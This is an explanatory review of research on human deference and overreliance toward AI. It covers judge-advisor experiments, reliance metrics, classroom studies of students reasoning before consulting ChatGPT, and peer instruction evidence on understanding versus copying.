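# Does reasoning together before consulting AI reduce deference to it?

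## What deference to AI is and how it is measured

Deference to AI means adopting an AI system's output without a reason of one's own for thinking it right. Psychologists and computer scientists study it under several names, mostly in experiments where people answer questions with an AI's advice on the screen. Much of the practical argument is about whether it matters what a student with an essay question, or a doctor with a puzzling scan, does before asking an AI. More and more teachers think it does, and ask students to think, write or talk first.

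A think-first routine is any procedure that makes people record their own answer or reasons before they see the AI's output. Experimenters usually distinguish two workflows. In a one-step workflow, the person sees the case and the AI's output together. In a two-step workflow, the person records a provisional answer, then sees the output and may revise. The two-step workflow is one kind of cognitive forcing, which is any step, such as a simple delay, imposed at the moment of decision to interrupt quick acceptance.

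### The vocabulary

An office worker who forwards a chatbot's summary of a contract without opening the contract has deferred to the chatbot, even if the summary is perfect. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call something very close to this "cognitive surrender", the adoption of AI outputs with minimal scrutiny. Nave, quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), contrasts it with using a calculator, which does the sum while the person stays in charge of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person mistakes it for their own.

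Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own checking, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, for example by copying the wrong year for a treaty from a chatbot. Underreliance means rejecting the AI when it is right, as when a writer overrules a spellchecker that has correctly flagged a word. Anchoring is the influence of the first answer seen or given on later judgement. A house's asking price shifts a buyer's estimate of its value towards that price, even if the buyer knows it is optimistic. One's own first guess can also be an anchor, a risk that *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) notes for two-step workflows.

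Deference concerns a person's reasons for accepting an AI's answer, while overreliance is measured by how often people accept wrong answers. A student who copies a correct year from a chatbot defers without overrelying. A radiologist who carefully examines a wrong AI finding and is persuaded by it has overrelied, but for reasons of her own. Experiments nearly always count outcomes, so they provide only indirect evidence about deference.

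### Why thinking first might help

The argument for think-first routines has four steps. People form a first answer before the AI can frame the problem for them. They can then see where the AI's output disagrees with their answer, which they couldn't do if they had none. Seeing a disagreement prompts them to check. If they have also discussed the problem with others, that discussion has already exposed some of their weaker reasons.

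There is decent evidence that deference to AI depends on when people see its output. *First Impressions* (2026) tested AI summaries of user reviews and found that they swayed readers most when they came first, especially if they were negative. People who had already read the reviews often did not revise their judgments after seeing an AI summary, though other people's reviews protected them rather than their own reasoning. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. That pattern did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers.

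The most direct test of answering first comes from research on human advice. *Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) reports five studies comparing people who formed a judgement before receiving advice with people who received the advice first. The Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* describes experiments in which participants guessed the age of a person in a photograph. One experiment, with 1,232 participants, gave some of them deliberately bad advice, such as that a 40-year-old man was 20 or 60. Those who saw the advice first anchored on it and became less accurate. They also did worse with good advice, because they treated the number as a starting point and moved away from it. Those who guessed first were more accurate overall, and both groups were more accurate than people who had no advice.

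So the first step holds up fairly well, but the same research makes the third look shakier. When advice lay far from their own first guess, people lost confidence in it and tended to ignore it. They were reacting to the disagreement without checking the advice. This served them well here because the distant advice was often the planted bad advice, but it would have hurt them if the distant advice had been right. Another of the five studies found that people who saw advice first were more likely to search for additional cues.

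### Why it might backfire

Psychologists have studied this problem for decades with a design called the judge-advisor system. A "judge" estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. An "advisor", who may be a person, a group or an algorithm, supplies another estimate. The judge then gives a final answer. The standard measure of influence is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

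Suppose the judge first says 400 km, the advisor says 600 km, and the judge settles on 450 km. The weight is 50 ÷ 200, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it fully. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it does not measure whether the advice was good.

People generally move their estimates too little towards advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advice from sources that sounded poor, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards sources that sounded good. Moving about halfway would be rational, because the average of two independent estimates is usually more accurate than either one. This tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than someone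 else's is called egocentric discounting.

If people treat advice this way once they have an opinion, a routine that makes sure they have one could make them worse at using a good AI. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) tested something close to this in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*. Sixty-seven students estimated the calories in 20 foods, with a small payment for accuracy. Half saw the food's name, typed an estimate, and then saw five estimates from earlier participants before giving a final answer. The other half, who worked "blindfolded", saw a letter in place of the name, along with six other people's estimates, so they had no basis for a view of their own.

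The blindfolded students were more accurate but less confident than the students who knew what the food was. Their average error was 66.0 calories, against 76.2 for the informed students. The informed students had improved on their first estimates, which were off by 91.2 calories on average, but they left them unchanged in 52.5% of cases. Averaging the six numbers would have cut the error to about 55 calories.

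In a second study, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested whether the gap arose because participants had typed a first answer and then defended it. This time the informed participants saw the food's name and the advice together and typed nothing beforehand. The gap barely changed, at 76.0 against 66.1. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that neither commitment to a first answer nor anchoring on a recorded number caused it. Their explanation is that people discount other people's opinions because they have access only to the reasons behind their own. They allow that commitment could be powerful where an opinion is public or where changing it threatens a person's self-image. Their participants answered neutral questions alone at a computer, so the result may not apply to a student who has just argued for an answer in front of classmates.

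This result does not carry over straightforwardly to someone using a chatbot. The blindfolded students had six independent opinions to combine, and most of their advantage came from weighting them evenly. With a single advisor, a blindfolded person can do little except copy the advice, which is pure deference. The advisors were also fellow students, no better informed than the people they advised. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel point out that discounting advice reduces accuracy less when the judge knows more than the advisor. By the same logic, it reduces accuracy more when the advisor knows more, as a current AI model does compared with many of the students using it.

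Confidence probably explains much of why people defer to AI or resist it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 trials in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was at its lowest and 35.9% when it was at its highest. The association remained after the analysis controlled for whether the AI and the person were right. The study had only 27 participants, so the exact figures are imprecise, but the pattern suggests that a routine that raises confidence without raising accuracy would make people resist right outputs as well as wrong ones.

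### Counting errors of both kinds

For yes/no decisions the two basic measures are simple shares:

overreliance = wrong AI outputs accepted ÷ all wrong AI outputs

underreliance = right AI outputs rejected ÷ all right AI outputs

In a hypothetical example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes/no cases. Group A sees its outputs straight away and accepts 76 of the 80 right ones and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. Group B thinks about each case before seeing the output, and accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong output in a yes/no task means giving the right answer, so both groups get 80 cases right (76 + 4 for Group A and 70 + 10 for Group B). The last row of the table shows what would happen if Group B accepted fewer right outputs but the same number of wrong ones.

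| | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 76 | 16 | 80% | 5% | 80 |
| Group B | 70 | 10 | 50% | 12.5% | 80 |
| Group B, more suspicious | 62 | 10 | 50% | 22.5% | 72 |

Overreliance falls from 80% to 50%, but the number of correct answers does not rise. In the third row, overreliance falls just as much and the score drops by eight. Less deference is therefore not the same as better judgement, at least if judgement is measured by correct answers. Neither group beats the AI alone, since accepting every output would also have scored 80.

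In general, if the AI is right with probability *p*, the share of cases correct is *p* × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − overreliance). A drop in overreliance raises this share only if underreliance rises by less than (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* times as much. At 80% accuracy that ratio is one quarter, so Group B's 30-point drop in overreliance was exactly offset by its 7.5-point rise in underreliance. At 95% accuracy the ratio is one nineteenth, and a rise of only about 1.6 points would offset the same drop. The more accurate the AI, the less a think-first routine can increase underreliance without lowering the share of cases correct. This calculation counts every error equally. Group B might do better than the other group where accepting a wrong output does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

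People who follow an AI equally often can also differ widely in accuracy. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right on seven of ten decisions and a person follows it on seven. The person can get 4, 6, 8 or 10 decisions right, depending on which seven they follow. Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" in a looser sense, to mean following the AI more often than it is right. By that standard, Group B relies on the AI to the right degree, because it accepts 80 outputs and the AI is right 80 times, even though the group makes 20 mistakes.

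Group A is realistic. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, participants in Shaw and Nave's research accepted right AI answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time, which gives underreliance of 7% and overreliance of 80%. The trade-off in the table has also been observed in real people. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help, and showed some of them a second opinion alongside the AI's on every review. Overreliance fell, underreliance rose, and accuracy did not change significantly. Much of the problem came from second opinions that disagreed with the AI when the AI was right. In a third experiment, participants could choose when to request a second opinion. In some cases, those who requested one overrelied less without underrelying more, but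 only where the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. Visible disagreement therefore makes people less willing to follow an AI, but it is harder to make them less willing only when the AI is wrong.

The overreliance figure can also overstate deference, because a person who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, measures overreliance as the share of wrong answers people give when the AI is wrong. This share was 66% for tutors and 75.5% for crowd workers who saw only the AI's label. A control group that saw no AI suggestions also gave wrong answers in these cases, but at a significantly lower rate. Only the difference between the two rates reflects the AI's influence.

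Recording a first answer solves this problem, because the experimenter can then set aside the cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes one common measure, the switch fraction, as how often people change their initial answer to the AI's. Finer measures track the share of cases in which people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and the share in which they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 used this kind of design.

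Switch fraction and weight of advice both require people to answer before seeing the AI's output, so an experiment that measures everyone this way can't show what effect answering first has. Testing that effect requires a comparison group that sees the output straight away. Neither measure can be computed for that group, so the comparison has to rely on final accuracy and on the cruder shares of right and wrong outputs accepted.

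### Answers, reasons and discussion

"Think first" covers at least three different activities, and the literature often doesn't distinguish between them. The least demanding is recording an answer, such as by ticking a box or typing a number. This gives the person something to compare with the AI's output, but it may do little more. In the calorie studies, informed participants who typed an estimate before seeing advice had an average final error of 76.2, compared with 76.0 for those who typed nothing. These groups came from separate experiments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

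Recording reasons takes more work than recording only an answer, but it gives students more to check. An engineering student who has written "the beam fails at the joint because the load is off-centre" can check whether the AI's answer mentions the load, whereas one who has written "B" can see only that the AI chose C. But on Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's account, people discount advice because they have ready access to their own reasons, so writing those reasons out could increase the discounting as easily as it helps the checking. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, also argue that people who have thought hard about a decision are more likely to reveal their preliminary conclusion when they ask for advice, which anchors the advisor. Their work concerns human advisors, but a student who pastes a draft answer into an AI prompt gives up some of the chance of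 an independent second opinion.

Sharing reasons with peers lets other people scrutinise them. Educators say students externalise their reasoning when they put their reasons into speech, writing or a diagram that others can inspect. A thinking routine, in the sense developed at Harvard's Project Zero, is a short, repeatable sequence of classroom steps for doing this. If people discount others' opinions because they can't see the reasons behind them, hearing those reasons should help. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* argues roughly this, saying that some discounting protects people from misleading information and that argument lets them correct it when it goes too far. But discussion also makes positions public, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel would expect people to become more committed to them as a result. Discussion also makes the group's opinions less independent.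 They cite earlier work in which people were overconfident when sources that had influenced one another agreed, but more accurate and less confident when the sources were independent.

If students write down answers, explain their reasons and discuss them in groups before opening a chatbot, and then resist its mistakes, any of those three steps could be responsible. Separating their effects would take an experiment with four groups: one that goes straight to the AI, one that first records an answer, one that also writes down reasons, and one that also discusses those reasons.

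## Engineering students who reasoned in groups before asking ChatGPT

In autumn 2025, two engineering classes at Qatar University went through this whole sequence. Students thought alone, talked in pairs and groups, and consulted ChatGPT only at set points. There was no comparison class that followed less of the sequence. In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), Qadir and Khan, who taught the courses, describe the lessons and what 140 students said about them.

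Many teachers now hear similar advice. The university lecturer Kennedy Albar argues in The Straits Times' *For students, ‘try first’ is good advice in the age of AI* (2026) that the problem with students' use of AI is that they turn to it too soon. In *AI has changed the way my students write and that worries me* (2026), Albar worries that students may come to treat access to well-phrased answers as knowledge. Singapore's education ministry writes in a letter to The Straits Times, *Schools guide students to use AI purposefully for learning* (2026), that teachers may withhold AI where that suits the lesson and that students should still have chances for "productive struggle". A reader replied in The Straits Times' *How will we know if AI safeguards in schools work?* (2026) that such safeguards are sensible but describe what is intended rather than what results. The reader also recalled that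 the education minister had told parliament in February that the ministry had no data from Singapore on whether AI use erodes cognitive abilities.

### Two thinking routines and two AI consultations

Project Zero is a research centre at the Harvard Graduate School of Education. Qadir and Khan took two of its thinking routines from Ron Ritchhart and Mark Church's book *The Power of Making Thinking Visible* (2020). Qadir and Khan call the routines proven but cite only the book as support, and their own study doesn't compare lessons with and without a routine.

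In Question Sorts, students write questions about a topic and then place them on two scales: how much thought each question is likely to prompt and how much they care about the answer. The Qatar classes used a simpler version, in which groups sorted their questions into clarifying questions about facts and generative questions about implications or possibilities. In the computer networks course, where the topic was the ethics of the Internet, "What does an IP address identify?" would be a clarifying question and "Who should decide which countries get addresses?" a generative one.

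In Peel the Fruit, students work inwards from what is obvious. The skin is what anyone can observe, such as that IP addresses, the numbers that direct Internet traffic, identify devices. Beneath it are the mechanisms, such as central registries handing out addresses in blocks, which means somebody decides who gets them and on what principle. The core is the ethical point that a technical arrangement can create digital inequality and build in power relations. Each group drew these layers as a diagram.

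The activity filled two 50-minute sessions and had seven phases:

1. Students worked alone on provocative warm-up questions.
2. Pairs wrote questions about the topic. Groups of four or five then sorted them and picked the two most thought-provoking of each kind.
3. Each group explored one of its top questions with ChatGPT or, in the networks course, a custom version of it. The prompt had to take the form "Summarize multiple perspectives on...".
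4. Each group chose one concept and drew its Peel the Fruit diagram.
5. The groups asked the AI to criticise or extend the diagram ("What ethical issues or real-world examples are missing from our analysis?") and noted which replies added something or challenged their thinking.
6. The instructor led a discussion connecting the groups' ideas.
7. Students answered a closing question alone: "How did our group's collective intelligence change after consulting GenAI?"

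So the students first consulted ChatGPT after producing questions but before analysing anything in depth. (Elsewhere in the paper, Qadir and Khan imply that Peel the Fruit began before any AI use, but their account of the method puts it after.) This makes the routine a weaker case of thinking first than it sounds, because students who have only a question have little to compare with an AI's reply. They had already read ChatGPT's summary of the perspectives on their question before they put an analysis on paper, and some of what they drew may have come from it. Only the second consultation resembles a two-step workflow, and even there the students' provisional answer was not entirely their own.

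### What the students and instructors reported

Of the 183 students in the two courses, 140 filled in a questionnaire during the second session. When asked how they preferred to learn, 50% chose group work with AI, 29% AI alone, 16% studying alone and 4% group work without AI. These preferences differed greatly between the courses.

| | Computer networks | Signals and systems |
|---|---|---|
| Students enrolled | 94 | 89 |
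| Questionnaires | 68 | 72 |
| Used AI "often" or "always" in the course | 74% | 49% |
| Preferred group work with AI | 34% | 65% |
| Preferred AI alone | 44% | 15% |

Qadir and Khan attribute the difference to familiarity, since the networks students had used a custom chatbot all term. That is plausible, but the courses also had different subjects and teachers, and the networks students were all women while the other course was mixed. Peer discussion without AI has a long research record, but the 4% for group work without AI means little here because discussion in these sessions always led up to an AI consultation.

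None of these preferences measures deference, since students who prefer working alone with AI and those who prefer groups may each either check its answers or copy them unchecked.

Of the students surveyed, 49% said it makes a "big difference" to learning whether they consult AI before, during or after group work. Another 41% said it matters "sometimes", 5% said it doesn't and 4% were unsure. The paper's abstract describes timing as "significantly affecting learning outcomes", which goes well beyond the survey item. The item was about students' opinions, and nobody measured learning outcomes. All the groups consulted the AI at the same two points, so students could compare that timing only with their own habits. The answers also don't show which timing students favoured, because someone who thinks AI is most useful at the start could also choose "big difference". To support the abstract's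 wording, Qadir and Khan would have had to give some groups the AI earlier than others, as experiments on early and late access do.

The instructors had also more or less taught the students the answer by explaining why human reasoning should come first and contrasting their approach with searching AI alone, which they associated with shallow engagement. Qadir and Khan acknowledge that students may have reported what seemed desirable instead of what they thought.

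The written comments are more informative. One networks student objected that ChatGPT's examples of Internet shutdowns included Iran and Turkmenistan but left out those in Gaza. She had her own reason for finding the output inadequate, so she wasn't deferring to it. Another wrote that she had relied too much on AI before the midterm exam and used it more strategically afterwards, but she didn't credit the group sessions for the change.

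The instructors' observations are the study's closest evidence on deference. Both instructors saw groups compare the AI's replies with their own analysis, argue over whether its suggestions were valid and notice biases. But the instructors had designed the lessons themselves, they give no counts, and students had been told to do this. The study had no control group, random assignment or planted error, and no record of how many AI suggestions each group accepted. It therefore shows what students thought and what their teachers noticed, but can't show whether the routine reduced deference.

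Qadir and Khan suggest that the networks students had learned something from relying on AI too much, but a larger survey gives little reason to expect experience to help. In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) questioned 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. Students who trusted AI more used it more routinely, and those who used it more routinely reported less reflection, less critical thinking and a weaker need to understand why an answer works. The link with reflection was the strongest. In the statistical model, routine use one standard deviation higher was associated with reflection 0.66 standard deviations lower. These links did not differ significantly by experience with AI or year of study.

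The survey relies on students' descriptions of themselves at a single moment, so less reflective students may simply turn to AI more. It also did not ask them to judge any AI output. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that students will grow out of uncritical use by themselves. Among other remedies, Choudhuri and colleagues propose group activities, where they expect classmates to quickly notice a shallow AI-generated contribution, but they did not test this.

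### What a test of deference would need

Modest changes could have turned the Qatar lesson into a test of whether reasoning first changes how groups respond to AI suggestions. The groups would skip the first consultation and later receive the same prepared AI reply, with eight suggestions for their diagrams. Two of the suggestions would be false, such as a claim that one government hands out all the world's IP addresses. Half the groups, chosen at random, would draw their diagrams before reading the reply, and the other half would read it first. The researchers would then count how many false suggestions each group accepted (overreliance) and how many true ones it rejected (underreliance). They could measure deference more directly by asking each group to write down why it accepted a suggestion. To find out whether discussion adds anything, they would also need students who do the same task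 alone.

Two classes would probably be too few. The 140 students who answered the questionnaire would make only about 30 groups, and because the members of a group decide together, each group counts as one case.

Planting errors in chatbot replies is practical. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a system that rewrote some replies to be wrong but still fluent, with no on-screen sign of the errors. It did this when a student's instructions to the chatbot were vague or incoherent, so some students saw more errors than others. A fair comparison of overreliance would fix the number of errors in advance.

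Researchers can also code how students respond to errors that ChatGPT happens to make. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) coded 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during quizzes. In 46 of them, students ignored correct advice and got the answer wrong. In 13, they followed advice that was both incorrect and irrelevant. The paper concludes that the students did not over-rely on AI, although in another 46 conversations they got the answer wrong by following advice that was correct but irrelevant. These counts also depend on how often ChatGPT made mistakes, so they are not rates of overreliance or underreliance.

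*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that research on overreliance has mostly used multiple-choice decisions. Quizzes have right answers, so they are much easier to score than a discussion of Internet ethics. If a group asks for several perspectives on who should control IP addresses, much of the reply will be neither right nor wrong, so the group could adopt all of it without thinking and make no errors that anyone could count.

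### Students who thought alone before asking AI

Zahra, He and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tennessee collected students' chat logs, which the Qatar study lacks. Their study, *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, followed 14 undergraduates through a statistics course in spring 2025. The routine had no group stage before the AI; it asked students to think on their own, then work with ChatGPT, then report how their thinking had changed. Students handed in their chat logs with their work, and each assignment carried about five marks for how well they had used the AI.

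Students most often used ChatGPT to check their work. They pasted in a draft and asked, "are all of my answers correct?" In many submissions, they copied the reply below their own answer and changed nothing. This fits poorly with the argument that thinking first protects people from deferring to AI, because these students had their own answers to compare with ChatGPT's but asked ChatGPT to make the comparison. A smaller number pasted in the assignment question and had ChatGPT answer it. Some used it to develop their thinking further. For example, one asked whether outliers affect a sample of 12 more than a sample of 1,000.

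Zahra (2026), in *Three Pathways of Student-AI Interaction*, measured this by coding 50 messages from the course. Passive review, which means accepting output with little scrutiny, made up 46% of the messages. Another 36% were strategic dialogue, in which students test their own reasoning against the AI's, and 18% were direct questions. The 46% figure may overstate how passive the students were, because the category also included messages that thanked the AI or described the assignment. The two human coders agreed on only 68% of messages.

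The students' scores on the Watson-Glaser test, a standard measure of critical thinking, did not change significantly. Their ratings of their own statistical skills rose, as did most of their ratings of their AI literacy. Neither result is good evidence about the routine, because the study had 14 students and no comparison group, and a term of ordinary teaching would also make most people more confident about statistics.

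*Fluency Without Evidence* (Zahra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter follow-up with 20 graduate students in two courses. Students had to state and justify a position before consulting the AI, which was instructed to reply only with questions. Self-rated AI literacy rose again, but self-rated critical thinking and scores on three knowledge questions did not change significantly. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

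Students in the follow-up carried out the routine unevenly, according to the logs. They explicitly stated their own position in about a quarter of their messages. That figure understates compliance, because the routine required a position only at the start of a conversation. Students also ignored about a quarter of the AI's questions, sometimes to paste in the next question from their instructor, and one complained that the questioning was "never ending". Of 104 submitted records, 9 had no retrievable content and 20 did not show who had written what. Several of those 20 contained only the AI's side.

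Some students did reconsider. One wrote that a question from the AI was "making me uncomfortable in a useful way", then recognised an urge to keep adding variables to an analysis until one worked. But a teacher can't assume that students thought first just because the assignment told them to, and a study that doesn't check may be testing a routine that many participants skipped.

### A randomised trial of writing first

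Randomised trials of AI in education often compare students who have AI with students who don't. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes several, including one in which 572 University of Nottingham students studied Esperanto with no AI, unrestricted ChatGPT, or ChatGPT and written guidance on using it to learn. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) is more relevant to thinking before consulting AI, because its students spent about 30 minutes writing an essay before they opened a chatbot. But all of them did so, and the trial compared two chatbots, so it didn't test the effect of writing first.

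Singh, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance*, did vary the order. In September 2023 they randomly split 97 graduate students on an online data course at the University of Michigan into three groups. Every student saw a faulty program and wrote a hint to help its author fix it. One group wrote without AI. Another could open a hint from GPT-4, then a leading model, whenever they liked. The third wrote their own hints, then saw GPT-4's and revised. The researchers deliberately let the AI's hints vary in quality and warned students that they might be wrong or incomplete. None of the 25 AI hints got the top score on a seven-point scale.

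The students who wrote first ended up with the best hints. About 45% of hints from the group without AI identified none of the program's mistakes, compared with 25% from the group with AI on demand and 12.5% from those who wrote first. Writing first was significantly better than having no AI. But the two groups with AI did not differ significantly in finding mistakes or leaving out irrelevant material, so the trial is stronger evidence for having AI than for delaying it. In the first week, writing first took a median of 28 minutes, compared with 12 with AI on demand, though most of that gap had gone by the second week. End-of-course test scores did not differ significantly between the groups.

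About 52% of the students who wrote first improved their hint after they saw the AI's. About 39% made changes that lowered its quality, in some cases alongside improvements. Some gave away the full solution when their original hint had not. One student deleted a correct fix, possibly because the AI's hint didn't mention it. With AI on demand, about 17% of hints showed signs of harm from the AI. This difference doesn't show that writing first makes people easier to mislead, because about a fifth of the on-demand group never opened the AI's hint, and without first drafts from that group, it is harder to tell what the AI changed. Still, writing first did not stop some students from replacing part of their own answer with something worse.

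Singh and colleagues do not report what share of the AI's wrong statements students accepted, so the trial does not measure overreliance. The students also worked alone, so it cannot show whether discussion reduces deference. Students in both AI groups did struggle to find mistakes that the AI had overlooked. Most of these were hard to spot, but one was trivial: the program rounded its output to five decimal places when the instructions said not to. Singh and colleagues suspect overreliance, but confirming it would require a comparison with how often students without AI caught the same mistake. If they are right, counting the false statements students accept would miss some overreliance, because students can also rely too much on an AI by not looking for mistakes beyond those it found.

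## Peer instruction: answer, discuss, answer again

We can't tell from the Qatar lessons or the Michigan trial what discussion contributes, because every Qatar student discussed and no Michigan student did. Research on peer instruction helps here. In this older classroom routine, students answer a question alone, discuss it with classmates and then answer it again. Long before chatbots, some researchers studying it asked whether students who change their answers after hearing someone else's have understood something or only copied, a question that now comes up about AI.

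### How the routine works

The physicist Eric Mazur developed peer instruction at Harvard in 1991. *Insights From the Science of Learning Can Inform Evidence-Based Implementation* (2018), a review of the method, traces it to a test given to physics students. Most could recite Newton's laws, but few could solve problems that depended on understanding them. Mazur gave the test to his own students and got similar results.

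Crouch and Mazur (2001), in *Peer Instruction*, describe the usual sequence. The teacher lectures briefly on an idea, then asks a multiple-choice question about it. Students take a minute or two to choose an answer and report it, often with a handheld voting device called a clicker. For the next two to four minutes, they try to convince their neighbours by explaining their reasoning. They vote again, and the teacher explains the answer. Students get a little credit for taking part but none for being right.

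Think-pair-share is similar to peer instruction but less structured. Students think alone, talk to a partner and then share their ideas with the class. The basic version doesn't require a vote, so a student can start the discussion without having chosen an answer.

Porter, Lee and colleagues, in *Peer Instruction: Do Students Really Learn from Peer Discussion in Computing?*, give an example from a 2010 computer architecture course. A program takes 100 seconds on one processor core, and 90% of that work can be split across several cores. Students had to choose how long it would take on four cores: 25, 32.5, 50 or 92.5 seconds, or none of these. The 90 seconds of divisible work shrink to 22.5 and the other 10 seconds don't change, so the answer is 32.5. A student who chose 25 had probably divided the whole 100 seconds by four, and a neighbour could point out that part of the program can't be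 divided.

On the first vote, 71% of the class were right, and after discussion 93% were. The students then answered a second question alone, which was identical except that the computer had two cores and the options had changed. The correct answer was now 55 instead of 32.5, so they couldn't just repeat the earlier one, and 93% again got it right. This was an easy question, with the formula on the slide, and most questions in the course produced less tidy results.

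### Understanding or copying

The second question came from an earlier study at the University of Colorado Boulder. Tin Tin Su, a biologist there, told Inside Higher Ed that she had wondered whether scores rose after discussion because students learned from each other or because a neighbour said, "Oh, B's the right answer". She and her colleagues tested this in a genetics course and reported the results in *Why peer discussion improves student performance on in-class concept questions* (Smith et al., 2009).

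The analysis covered 350 students and 16 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair tested the same concept with different stories. Students answered one question alone, discussed it in groups of about three and answered it again. They then answered the matched question alone. Nobody saw the correct answers or the class's responses until the end.

On average, 52% of students were right on the first vote, 68% after discussion and 73% on the matched question. Porter and colleagues reproduce the detailed results, which show how students did on the matched question depending on their earlier answers.

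| First vote | Vote after discussion | Share of students | Right on the matched question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48% | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 4% | 42% |
| Wrong | Right | 20% | 77% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 28% | 44% |

The matched question tests whether students deferred to a peer. A student who switched to the right answer, B, only because a neighbour chose it has no reasoning to apply to a new problem. If the 20% of students who switched from wrong to right had all been copying, they should have done about as well on the matched question as the students who stayed wrong. But 77% of them answered it correctly, compared with 44% of those who stayed wrong.

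Some copiers would have got the matched question right anyway, so 77% isn't the share of switchers who had understood. Suppose copiers did no better than the students who were wrong twice, and students who had understood did as well as those who were right throughout. Then about 72% of the switchers would have understood and 28% would have copied. The same calculation puts the share who had understood at 78% and 74% in the two computing courses where Porter and colleagues repeated the experiment. These estimates are rough, and they overstate how many learned from the discussion if the students who switched to the right answer were stronger to begin with than those who stayed wrong. Porter and colleagues' own estimate is higher, at 85–89%, but it counts every right answer to the matched question as a sign of understanding.

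Most students who adopted a classmate's right answer seem to have adopted some of the reasoning too, while a sizeable minority probably deferred. Smith and colleagues found that scores on the harder questions also rose markedly in groups where nobody was right at first, and where students therefore had no right answer to copy from each other.

Tips for Teachers' *Research Bite #73* points out that the study had no comparison group that skipped the discussion, so part of the improvement may have come from meeting the same concept twice.

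### Discussion, silent reflection and cartoons

A Canadian experiment had the comparison groups that the Colorado study lacked. In *When Talking Is Better Than Staying Quiet*, Lasry, Charles and colleagues gave three college physics classes, with 86 students in total, the same nine questions. Several asked about the acceleration of a ball thrown straight up, including at the top of its flight, where many people expect it to be zero. Students voted twice on each question. Between votes, one class discussed their answers for about a minute, while the other two either thought silently or looked at science cartoons meant to stop them thinking about physics. These two classes swapped tasks partway through, so that each question was used with both tasks.

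The share of right answers rose by 3.4 percentage points after the cartoons, 9.7 after silent reflection and 21.0 after discussion. Reflecting alone helped, but discussion helped about twice as much. Only one class discussed, and its students may have differed from the others, although the three classes had scored similarly on a physics test beforehand. A more important limitation for studying deference is that the students answered the same question twice and never a matched one, so some of the extra gain from discussion could have been copying.

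*Research-Based Implementation of Peer Instruction* (Vickrey et al., 2015) describes an experiment in an exercise physiology course that comes closer to closing both gaps. Researchers randomly assigned students to discuss in-class questions or answer them individually. The students who discussed the questions did significantly better on novel problems, which they could not have solved by remembering a neighbour's answer.

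Students may not need to commit to an answer before they discuss it. *Effective variations of peer instruction* (Lasry, Charles and Whittaker, 2016) compared a lecture class with three versions of peer instruction, which differed in whether students had to commit to an answer before discussion and whether they had to reach a consensus afterwards. All three versions beat the lectures on conceptual learning and traditional problem solving. Committing first made no measurable difference. The only difference found among the three versions was that students' views about physics became less like those of experts when they didn't have to reach a consensus.

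With 108 students in four groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Students who don't have to vote may also settle on an answer in their heads, which would make the groups more alike than they look. The experiment measured learning and attitudes, so a first vote might have made students less likely to copy without this showing up in the results. But the finding fits the calorie studies, where typing a first estimate also seemed to make little difference.

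Teachers and students often value the first vote anyway. Nicol and Boyle (2003), in *Peer Instruction versus Class-wide Discussion*, compared engineering students' experiences of the two sequences. According to a summary by Glessmer (2015), almost all preferred to think and vote alone first, and said this forced them to think for themselves. *Insights From the Science of Learning* also advises teachers to keep the step, on the grounds that trying to retrieve an answer from memory aids learning even when the attempt fails. But that argument is about remembering physics and has little bearing on resisting a bad answer. Mazur's own manual marks recording a first answer as optional. *Turning To Your Neighbor with Peer Instruction* (2013), a presentation from his group, still listed whether students should vote before discussing as an open question.

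### Why discussion helps and when it fails

In Porter and colleagues' results, 24% of students were right at first on the hardest questions in the architecture course, and about 47% were right after discussion. If students had simply gone along with most of their neighbours, discussion would usually have lowered the share of right answers, because most of the class started out wrong. The most likely explanation for the improvement is that a right answer is easier to defend. The student who says that 10 seconds of the program can't be divided has a reason that others can check, and the student who answered 25 seconds has no good reply.

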